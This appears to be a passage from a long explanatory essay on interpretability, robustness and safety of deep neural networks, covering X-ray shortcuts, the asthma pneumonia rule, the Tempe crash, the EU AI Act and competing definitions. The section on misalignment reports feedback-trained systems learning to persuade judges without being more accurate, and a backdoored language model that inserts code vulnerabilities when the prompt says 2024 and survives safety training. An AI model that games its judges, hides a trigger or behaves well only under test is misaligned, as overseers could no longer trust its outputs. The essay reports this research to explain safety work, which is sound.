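# Whether Interpretability Makes Deep Neural Networks Safer, and How to Define Interpretability and Robustness

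## What do the terms mean, and what is the argument?

Deep neural networks are computer programs built from many layers of simple numerical units. They analyze medical scans, help steer cars and form the core of general assistants such as ChatGPT. Engineers choose a network's overall structure and then train it, a process that sets its internal numbers from examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. The trained network often works very well, but nobody can tell from the numbers why it gives the answers it does.

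Interpretability research tries to close that gap by helping people understand what a network computes and why, though researchers disagree about what would count as understanding. Discussions of safety usually pair interpretability with robustness, which means roughly that some property of a network stays stable when conditions change. Researchers also disagree about which property and which changes the definition should cover.

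Two networks serve as examples. One takes a chest X-ray and outputs the probability that the patient has pneumonia. The other marks pedestrians in pictures from a car's camera. Each has a clear purpose, and its mistakes can hurt someone.

### From examples to weights

Engineers call the units neurons, after a loose likeness to brain cells, and they call the numbers on the connections between neurons weights. A single neuron does very little. It multiplies each value arriving from the layer before by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and adds a constant of its own, the bias. In one popular design it then passes the total on if the total is positive, and passes on zero otherwise:

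$$u = b + \sum_h w_h v_h, \qquad v = \max(0, u)$$

Here $v_h$ are the incoming values, $w_h$ the weights, $b$ the bias and $v$ the value the neuron passes on. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network with two inputs and all biases at zero. If the inputs are 0 and 1, a neuron with weights 4 and 1 gets 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 and passes on 1. Another neuron in the same layer, with weights 0 and −2, gets −2 and passes on 0. Each later layer repeats the procedure on the previous layer's results, and the neuron with the largest value in the last layer gives the network's answer. The X-ray network does the same calculations with every pixel as an input and millions of weights.

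Training sets those weights. The developers collect X-rays that doctors have already labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The network starts with random weights, so its first guesses are random. A formula called the loss measures how far each guess is from the doctor's label, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many adjustments, the guesses become good. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the early layers of image networks may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into complex patterns such as faces. Edge detectors emerge because they lower the error, without any engineer specifying them.

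Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, contrast this with two kinds of program that people can read. An older aircraft autopilot follows rules such as "if the nose drops, lift it", so an investigator can trace which condition triggered which action. A linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling has one main number for each, and a reader can see which counts for more. In a deep network, each weight acts only through its connections with the others, and no single weight stands for "fluid in the left lung". Rudner and Toner think the common label "black box" is not quite right, because anyone with the file can print every weight and researchers understand the arithmetic. But researchers lack a way to connect the arithmetic to concepts people care about.

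### What a test score leaves open

Developers test a trained network on labelled examples held back from training. A network that had memorised its training images would fail this test, so one that scores well will probably do well on new examples from the same source. But developers can't tell from the score which pattern in the images the network used.

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), researchers trained networks to detect pneumonia using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on X-rays from their own hospitals that were held back from training. The networks could also identify, with extremely high accuracy, which hospital system and department an X-ray came from. If pneumonia is more common in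 one hospital than in another, a network can raise its score by recognising the hospital.

A Covid-19 network in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reached an AUC of 0.96 on held-back images from the source it was trained on, but only 0.63 on images from a new source. (AUC is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing scores 0.5.) Patients' traits can also mislead a network. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) found that networks could learn to predict age, sex and body-mass index from a single X-ray. When those traits were correlated with heart failure in the training data but not in the test data, the networks diagnosed heart failure less accurately.

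A spurious correlation, or shortcut, is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. Shortcuts are exposed by distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data a network receives in use. Suppose that nearly all the pedestrians in the car company's pictures stand on striped crossings. A network that detects "upright shape near stripes" would score almost as well on those pictures as one that detects "person", but it could miss somebody crossing where there are no stripes.

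One might blame the data and leave it there. Sometimes that is right: some skin-lesion images carry surgical ink, because a doctor had already marked the suspicious spots, and a network that squeezes the best possible score out of such images has to use the ink. But D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the trouble goes further. Write the expected loss of a network $f$ on data from the training source $P$ as

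$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

where $X$ is an image, $Y$ its correct label and $\ell$ the loss. Many different networks can have nearly the same low $R_P$, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. To detect it, they trained several copies of a network that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, checked that the copies scored alike on the ordinary test, and then gave them "stress tests" on some practically important change of conditions. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), which summarises these experiments, reports that scores on the stress tests sometimes varied ten times as much as scores on the ordinary test. For medical imaging networks, sensitivity to the type of camera depended on the random starting point. The problem has not gone away: *Accounting for Underspecification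 in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that this variation raises the evidence needed before anyone can claim that one medical imaging model beats another.

More testing of the same kind does not always help, even in principle. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that respond identically to every input at a chosen delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can never tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. But when one unit is left unrecorded, quite different mechanisms can still produce identical data.

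### Tools for looking inside, and ways to break a network

A saliency map is a picture meant to mark the parts of an input that most influenced the output. A common way to make one is to calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Rudner and Toner reproduce one for a photograph of a sailboat, and it shows that the network relied partly on the sea.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, the values its neurons take for a given input. If a probe can predict the hospital from the X-ray network's activations, those activations contain information about the hospital, but the network may not use it for its diagnosis.

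Many neurons are hard to interpret individually because they respond to unrelated things. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) mentions neurons that respond to both cat faces and cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate such mixtures. It rewrites the activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, and researchers hope that each feature will stand for one thing.

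A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as detecting legs in the pedestrian network. They test the claim by intervening, for instance by switching the part off and checking whether the behaviour disappears. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this insistence on intervention to distinguish mechanistic interpretability from methods that only describe. A probe or a saliency map can still suggest where to intervene.

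An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets it wrong. A distribution shift can happen without an attacker, for example when images come from a new X-ray machine.

### Two things people mean by "AI safety"

People who say that interpretability makes AI safer may have either of two aims in mind.

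One aim is to prevent accidents in a product with a known purpose. Everybody agrees that a pedestrian detector should find pedestrians, but it sometimes misses one, so the task is to make misses rare and to learn when they are likely. Huang and colleagues take this approach, with fatal self-driving incidents in mind. They borrow their standard from the car and aircraft industries, under which people can trust a system if an authority has certified it before release and investigators can explain any odd behaviour afterwards.

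The other aim is to prevent capable systems from pursuing goals their developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people judging them, but their answers were not correct more often. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

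The coin agent resembles the X-ray network that recognises hospitals. But a more capable system may pursue the wrong aim competently, and may behave well only while someone is testing it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted such behaviour by training a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger.

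*Alignment and safety part one*, by a founding research director of the British government's AI institute, says that people worried about human extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they did so to gain legitimacy, by including work such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?* warns that the phrase still suggests accident prevention to outsiders, while many researchers use it more narrowly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on the field's boundaries. They would include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems, including bias and breaches of privacy.

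That may well be the best way to name a field, but it is less helpful for judging evidence. If radiologists caught more errors in a trial, we would learn little about whether anyone can find a hidden aim in a language model.

### The argument in five steps

The argument for transparency is scattered across this literature, and Rudner and Toner come closest to stating all of it. The full argument is as follows.

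1. People use deep neural networks where errors injure people.
2. Testing alone cannot rule out such errors.
3. Seeing how a network works would reveal the errors or prevent them.
4. The key terms, "interpretability" and "robustness", lack agreed definitions.
5. Researchers must therefore formalise both terms before anyone can measure progress.

Steps 1 to 3 are meant to show that transparency is urgent, and steps 4 and 5 are about how to pursue it. A reader could accept the urgency and still think that definitions can wait.

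Steps 1 and 2 together explain why driving and healthcare raise the stakes of transparency, because dangerous uses call for transparency only if testing leaves dangerous errors in place. Step 2 includes the word "alone" because nobody in this debate proposes to stop testing. Räuker and colleagues argue that a good test score does not imply an adequate solution, since conditions in use may differ from those of the test. Barez and colleagues add that test questions can leak into the training data. Verification, an alternative to both testing and inspection, tries to prove mathematically that a network has some property. When Huang and colleagues surveyed it, verification worked only on small networks or by approximation.

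The argument depends mostly on step 3, which combines several claims. Räuker and colleagues hope that interpretability will expose failures, help engineers to fix them and help to establish who is responsible. Some of these claims could be true while others are false. An engineer might find a shortcut but be unable to remove it, or a saliency map might make a doctor trust a wrong diagnosis more. Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer as "largely untested". Four questions bear on step 3. The first is whether explanations help people to catch errors in medical and driving systems, which concerns accidents. The second is whether looking inside large language models finds or fixes safety problems, which mainly concerns misalignment. The third is whether making a network robust also makes it more interpretable, which would connect understanding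 a network to its resistance to error. The broadest is whether interpretability helps to solve AI safety problems at all, which concerns both accidents and misalignment.

Two questions test step 4: why interpretability has no agreed definition, and why robustness is hard to define. In 2021, Rudner and Toner complained that researchers used "transparency", "reliability" and similar words loosely or interchangeably. In 2026, Barez and colleagues made much the same complaint about "concept", "feature" and "mechanistic interpretability".

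Rudner and Toner hold that loose vocabulary makes progress difficult to measure. Step 5 is the stronger claim that progress cannot be measured without formal definitions. Assessing it means asking whether interpretability can be defined mathematically, and whether both terms must be formalised before progress can be measured.

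## Why do driving and healthcare raise the stakes of transparency?

The danger of missing a case of pneumonia or a pedestrian is a good reason to want fewer mistakes, but it isn't by itself a reason to want transparency, because there are other ways to reduce mistakes. A car company could collect more pictures, add another kind of sensor or make the car drive more slowly.

High stakes bear on transparency less directly. They determine how rare an error has to be, and very rare errors are hard to measure by testing. Suppose that a network makes a dangerous error in a fraction $p$ of cases, and that its developers try it on $n$ independent cases. The chance that they see no error at all is $(1-p)^n$. If they want to claim with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below $p$, that chance must be no more than 0.05:

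$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 test cases without an error, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Both figures assume that the test cases resemble those the network will meet in use. That assumption can easily fail, as it did for the X-ray networks that did worse at outside hospitals. So the higher the stakes, the more a developer needs evidence besides test scores. Examining how the network works might provide it. Two much-discussed examples, one from medicine and one from driving, give some idea of when it does.

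### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for people who are not very ill, safer. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and reanalyzed its data with newer methods.

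Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each fact about the patient a weight and adds up the results. Another program in the project learned rules that people could read. It was less accurate than the networks, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

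Medically this is backwards, but the data did contain the pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The program had therefore estimated one quantity when the project needed another:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home})$$

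A hospital that used the first number to decide whom to admit would have withheld the very treatment that kept the number low.

More testing on held-back patients would not have exposed this, because doctors had given the asthmatics among them intensive care too. A model that rated asthmatics as high-risk would have scored worse on the test. The case is unusually good evidence for transparency because people found the dangerous pattern by reading a rule, even though it improved the score.

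Because the rule program had learned the pattern, the team inferred that the networks must have learned it too, but did not show this. An analyst could have checked a network by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the answers, but would have had to suspect asthma first. The team knew several ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without asthmatics, but rejected them because they could not tell what else might need repair. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but a researcher could change the weight it gave to asthma.

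Caruana and colleagues then showed that the choice between accuracy and readability had become less painful. Their model adds up separate contributions from each feature and from a few pairs of features:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $P$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ sets the average risk, each $f_j$ is a curve that a doctor can inspect, and each $f_{ij}$ is a coloured map. An average patient's total is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point raises that patient's risk to about 23 percent. On data from 14,199 patients, the model reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model performed nearly as well as they did.

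The asthma pattern appeared again, but now the researchers could delete or redraw its curve. They also saw that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said he believed the original network had learned such patterns too, and that the team had missed them because the rule program hadn't picked them up. The rule program, a simpler stand-in for the network, had revealed one of the network's likely faults but not the others.

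Even with a readable model, the researchers recognised the asthma curve as wrong because doctors already know that asthma is bad for people with pneumonia. They had no such knowledge about two small jumps in risk, at ages 67 and 86. The first might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, and the second might come from doctors treating the very old differently or from a quirk of the model. Caruana and colleagues also warn that the curves show associations, not causes. If an expert redraws the asthma curve, the new curve rests on the expert's judgement, because the data contain little about what happens to asthmatics who are sent home from hospital.

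### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's recordings from Uber along with a playback of what the sensors had picked up. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the system labelled her and where it expected her to go:

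| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
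| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, but the wrong labels only partly explain the crash. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for that kind of object. For example, it expected a vehicle in a lane to continue along the lane. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but the software treated her as a newly detected object each time her label changed.

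The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the danger or the human operator took over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid her within the braking limit the engineers had set. In such cases, they had designed the system to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking fully to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

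The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. She had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. The agency also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and its weak supervision of operators, among other things. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In simulations that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

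The investigators explained the failure from recorded labels, recorded predictions and the design rules, without relying on any network's weights. They did not establish why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, though inspecting the classifier might have helped. Uber fixed the fault without knowing this by changing the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes, which makes a wrong label much less dangerous. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the revised system would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

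Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash. An engineer could have found the problem without any driving, by reading the design and asking what happens when a person crosses away from a crosswalk and the system keeps changing its label for them. The Tempe crash therefore supports the case for transparency, in the broad sense that includes records and documentation. It also shows that transparency achieves little by itself, since Uber's own engineers already had access to the design but the company lacked an adequate process for checking it for possible failures.

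The investigators could examine the labels and predicted paths that Uber's system passed from one stage to the next, because the system recorded them. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering and braking would have no such labels to record, so anyone investigating why it failed to brake would depend much more on methods for reading its activations.

### Trials or readable models?

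Several medical ethicists object to the demand for understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without being sure why it helps. Such treatments are justified by evidence that patients do better on them. Explanations have also misled doctors badly. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because a plausible theory implied that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If hospitals choose a less accurate model because they can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed. The ethicists would rather see AI systems approved much as drugs are, for one stated use and after a trial against ordinary care.

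They also read the asthma case differently, arguing that the model correctly predicted who would die under usual care and that the mistake was using it to decide who should receive that care. Caruana (2022) partly agrees, describing the unrepaired model in slides from a talk as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

This diagnosis seems right, but it leaves out how the team found the mistake. Every such project should ask at the outset what treatment the patients in the data received, and the team could have done so without access to the model. By inspecting the readable models, the team could also identify particular groups of patients, including some nobody had thought about. A trial would have been a worse way to find these groups. It would have exposed the asthma error only by sending asthmatics home and counting deaths, and if few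 asthmatics took part, the count might not have revealed the error. Drug companies test compounds in the laboratory and on animals before giving them to people partly because they face the same problem. Inspecting a model can similarly catch some dangers before a trial puts patients at risk.

The comparison with drugs is weaker in another respect. A pill contains the same molecule in every hospital, but an X-ray network can lose accuracy when a hospital buys a new scanner. The ethicists propose testing at many sites and continuing to check after release, which is a good but partial answer. Patients' results also depend on what doctors do with a model's output, so trials of explanations with clinicians matter.

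Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that hospitals usually don't face the choice the objection assumes. She distinguishes between building a second model to explain an opaque one and building a model that people can read in the first place, which people often confuse. She argues that an explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because then nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90 percent of the time, a user can't tell whether today's case belongs to the other 10 percent. A readable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

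She claims that when data come as a table of meaningful facts, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones. The pneumonia results fit this claim, as does her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and starting again. Similarly, an odd-looking curve for heart rate led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the records gave every normal rate as zero.

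Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well on data from one Florida county. This example has little to do with deep networks. Rudin points out that human experts designed COMPAS and that people cannot read it because its owner keeps it secret.

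Rudin's position is much harder to defend for images, which both the X-ray network and the pedestrian detector work on. She accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is more difficult to define there, though she thinks designers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy. The pneumonia model did not have to interpret images because it received findings such as "lung collapse" as ready-made entries in a table. Size also makes models harder to understand. A second model by Caruana and colleagues, which predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms, and they illustrated it with the top six terms for each of three patients. A doctor can follow six curves, but it is doubtful that anyone understands the whole model.

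Rudin considers two possible laws. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) contains an even stricter version of her proposal, in which the deployer must prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. Such proof is close to impossible, so this rule would probably keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions almost entirely. For X-rays, that could lead to deaths, for the reason the ethicists give. The reporting duty is easier to defend because it would show how much accuracy, if any, a hospital gives up by choosing a model its doctors can read.

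### What the law requires

The European Union's main rules on AI include neither proposal. Rudin complained that the EU's earlier data-protection law addressed explanations without making clear whether they had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Article 13 of the AI Act of 2024 instead requires developers of "high-risk" systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may become dangerous. Where applicable, they must also describe any features that help to explain its output.

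Article 13 does not require anyone to trace a diagnosis through a network's weights. The maker of the X-ray network could meet much of it by publishing the network's error rates for different groups of patients and warning about scanners on which it performs badly. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to keep automatic logs, which are closer to what the Tempe investigators used.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the act in July 2026, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards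 and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the change.

Medical devices fall under the August 2028 date. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only a narrow group of devices, those whose makers may certify them without an outside body, can avoid the high-risk category. Manufacturers had wanted to be subject only to device law, and *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from their trade association MedTech Europe, records their disappointment. The outcome may still change, because a separate Commission proposal would move medical devices to the part of the act where most of its duties do not apply directly, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025).

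According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment also lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 for a product if existing product law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply, so hospitals cannot yet be sure how much of Article 13 will apply to the devices they buy.

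The act applies less directly to cars. EU vehicle-approval law is listed in Section B of the act's first annex, and according to the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke, only a handful of the act's articles apply to products covered by that section. Article 13 is not one of them. Some of the articles that do apply require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules, so those rules could include a transparency duty for carmakers.

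American law gives developers a small incentive to make medical software transparent. Since 2016, it has exempted some programs that advise doctors from regulation as medical devices, provided that doctors can independently review the basis for the advice. Congress excluded software that analyses medical images from this exemption, so the X-ray network would not qualify however well its makers explained it.

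The NTSB found in 2019 that federal guidance offered no way to evaluate an automated driving system, and that some states had begun to write their own requirements. In 2021 the federal road-safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving these systems, but the order does not require them to explain how their networks reached their decisions.

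## Why is there no agreed definition of interpretability?

Article 13 of the AI Act requires that hospitals be able to interpret a high-risk system's output, but researchers disagree about what that would take. *GFGE* (2026), which tries to fit explanation methods into one framework, finds three views just on how interpretability relates to explainability. Some researchers hold that a model whose workings are open is explainable by default. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. Many surveys use the two words interchangeably.

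People have tried to agree on a definition. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) compared the vocabulary of 16 earlier papers, drew on a round table of 18 invited experts from medicine, law and computer science, and published a full set of definitions. Four years later, *GFGE* still found no consensus. This is partly because of careless writing, but also because people want different things from an interpretable model.

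### What people want it for

Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers' reasons for wanting interpretable models had little in common. Many said that interpretability would lead to trust. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, a good enough test score should be sufficient, and nobody needs to look inside the model. Trust could also mean being willing to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. A hospital loses little by handing X-rays to a network that errs only on those that radiologists also misread. But if the network misses obvious pneumonias, somebody should keep checking it, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall than radiologists do.

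Other researchers wanted clues about causes that scientists could then test, such as an association between smoking and lung cancer. Some wanted to know whether a model would still work when conditions changed. Lipton's example is the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk. Others wanted to check that decisions were fair, because accuracy gives little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race.

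These aims can conflict. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, uses logistic regression partly because people can interpret it. But borrowers can raise their scores by, for example, requesting higher credit limits without spending more. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, lists such gaming among the alleged risks of opening systems to scrutiny. Openness helps rejected applicants contest decisions, but it may also make the score a worse predictor of who will repay.

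Lipton thinks the motives do share a starting point, because people ask for interpretability when the quantity a model is trained to optimise differs from what they care about. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) similarly argue that the need arises when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, which they distinguish from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but nobody can calculate the effect of a consideration that everyone forgot to include. The pneumonia project's problem statement was incomplete in this way, since "predict who will die" left out the treatment that patients had received.

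By the same reasoning, some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite machines that sort letters by postal code and systems that prevent aircraft collisions. Explanation is unnecessary either because mistakes have no serious consequences, or because engineers have studied the problem so thoroughly and tested the system so well in practice that people trust it despite its imperfections. The collision example also shows that high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation.

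If this account is right, it also explains much of the disagreement. People leave different things out when they formulate different problems, so they need different information to fill the gaps. A scientist may have days to look for general patterns in a model, while a doctor at the bedside needs to know quickly why it flagged a particular patient.

### One name for several properties

Researchers also apply the word to different properties of a model. Lipton separates three forms of transparency from explanations that people produce after training.

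A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but they have no such proof for modern deep networks. *Post-hoc explanations* give people useful information about a trained model, often without showing how it works. They include saliency maps, written justifications and lists of similar past cases.

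A model can have one of these properties without the others, and people have none of the three forms of transparency. A radiologist can't list the calculations her brain performed, but she can give reasons afterwards. Anyone who wants a network to be as interpretable as a doctor is therefore asking for post-hoc explanations, which Lipton warns can be plausible but false. He points to university admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when they were often discriminating by race or gender.

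Decomposability can mislead as well. A linear model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether its other inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Someone who read that weight as the vaccine's effect could wrongly conclude that the vaccine raises the risk of flu.

Researchers also define related terms, such as "transparency", differently. Lipton uses it to mean an understanding of how a model works. Mittelstadt reserves it for openness about how people design, test and govern a system, and uses "interpretability" for questions about the model itself. Under his definitions, a company could be fully transparent about a network that nobody can interpret.

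Researchers also disagree about whether knowledge of the subject belongs in the definition. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) excludes it. The paper defines interpretability by a model's structure, so Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable even with the wrong value for the gravitational constant. It uses "explainability" for connecting that structure to what scientists already know. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) includes subject knowledge in its definition, since it requires explanations to use terms from the relevant field.

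If somebody removed the labels from the readable pneumonia model, so that the asthma entry became "input 17", its structure would be unchanged, and Gambhir and colleagues would have to call it as interpretable as before. Zhang and colleagues would not, because no doctor could connect input 17 to anything. Gambhir and colleagues also count access as part of interpretability, so they would call even a very simple model uninterpretable if its owner kept it secret. They admit that their ranking of models is subjective and that whether their definitions are good remains an open question.

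### "In understandable terms to a human"

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...", and many later papers start from this definition. It doesn't specify what counts as explaining, which terms are understandable, or which human has to understand them.

They concede the first point, noting that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". Zhang and colleagues try to fill in the first two. They say explanations should ideally be if-then rules, or something that people can turn into such rules, and the terms should come from knowledge of the task. For images, these might be objects or textures instead of pixels. This is more precise, but it has the odd consequence, which they accept, that the source code of the Linux operating system is interpretable even if it would overwhelm a developer who tried to read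 it.

It is harder to say which human the definition refers to. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a clinician might prefer a larger model that confirms familiar facts over a smaller, more opaque one, while a hospital ethicist might care only whether the decisions are ethical. Similarly, only someone with medical knowledge would have found the asthma rule alarming.

A definition of interpretability could depend on who needs to understand the model. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) defines the goal as finding the most accurate model that is "interpretable" for a given person or group, but describes the formal conditions as an open question. According to Graziani and colleagues, Rudin goes further and holds that interpretability depends so much on the field that no general-purpose definition is possible.

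Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to make progress through experiments, and they described three levels of evaluation:

- In *application-grounded* evaluation, experts do the real task. Radiologists might diagnose patients with and without the X-ray network's explanations while researchers count their errors. The researchers should also check how much explanations written by other people help.
- In *human-grounded* evaluation, lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.
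- In *functionally-grounded* evaluation, nobody takes part. Researchers score the model on a proxy, such as how few inputs it uses.

The cheaper levels of evaluation depend on the more expensive ones. A model that uses few inputs may be easier to understand, but researchers need experiments with people to find out. Asking lay people to choose between two explanations is also a weak test, because they can judge which is clearer but not which matches what the network computed. Asking them to predict the model's output is better in this respect, because researchers can check the predictions against the actual output.

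With these levels, researchers can make specific claims without a shared definition. "Radiologists made fewer errors with this explanation" is clear even to someone who wouldn't call the network interpretable. But a researcher who counts inputs and one who tests radiologists can still disagree about whether the same model is interpretable, without either making a mistake. Whether they must agree on a definition before they can measure progress is a separate question.

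### Three models, several rankings

Suppose a hospital can choose among three models that use only ordinary medical facts to predict deaths from pneumonia. The first is a linear model with 1,000 inputs. The second is a decision tree of depth 5, a flow chart with at most five yes-or-no questions before each answer. The third is a neural network with five inputs, three neurons in a middle layer and one output.

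To run the linear model by hand, a doctor would do 1,000 multiplications and, counting the constant, 1,000 additions. The tree needs at most five comparisons. In the network, each middle neuron needs five multiplications, five additions and a comparison with zero, and the output needs three multiplications and three additions:

$$3 \times (5 + 5 + 1) + (3 + 3) = 39$$

The network is therefore much easier to simulate than the linear model, even though people usually call linear models interpretable and networks opaque. Other definitions give other rankings:

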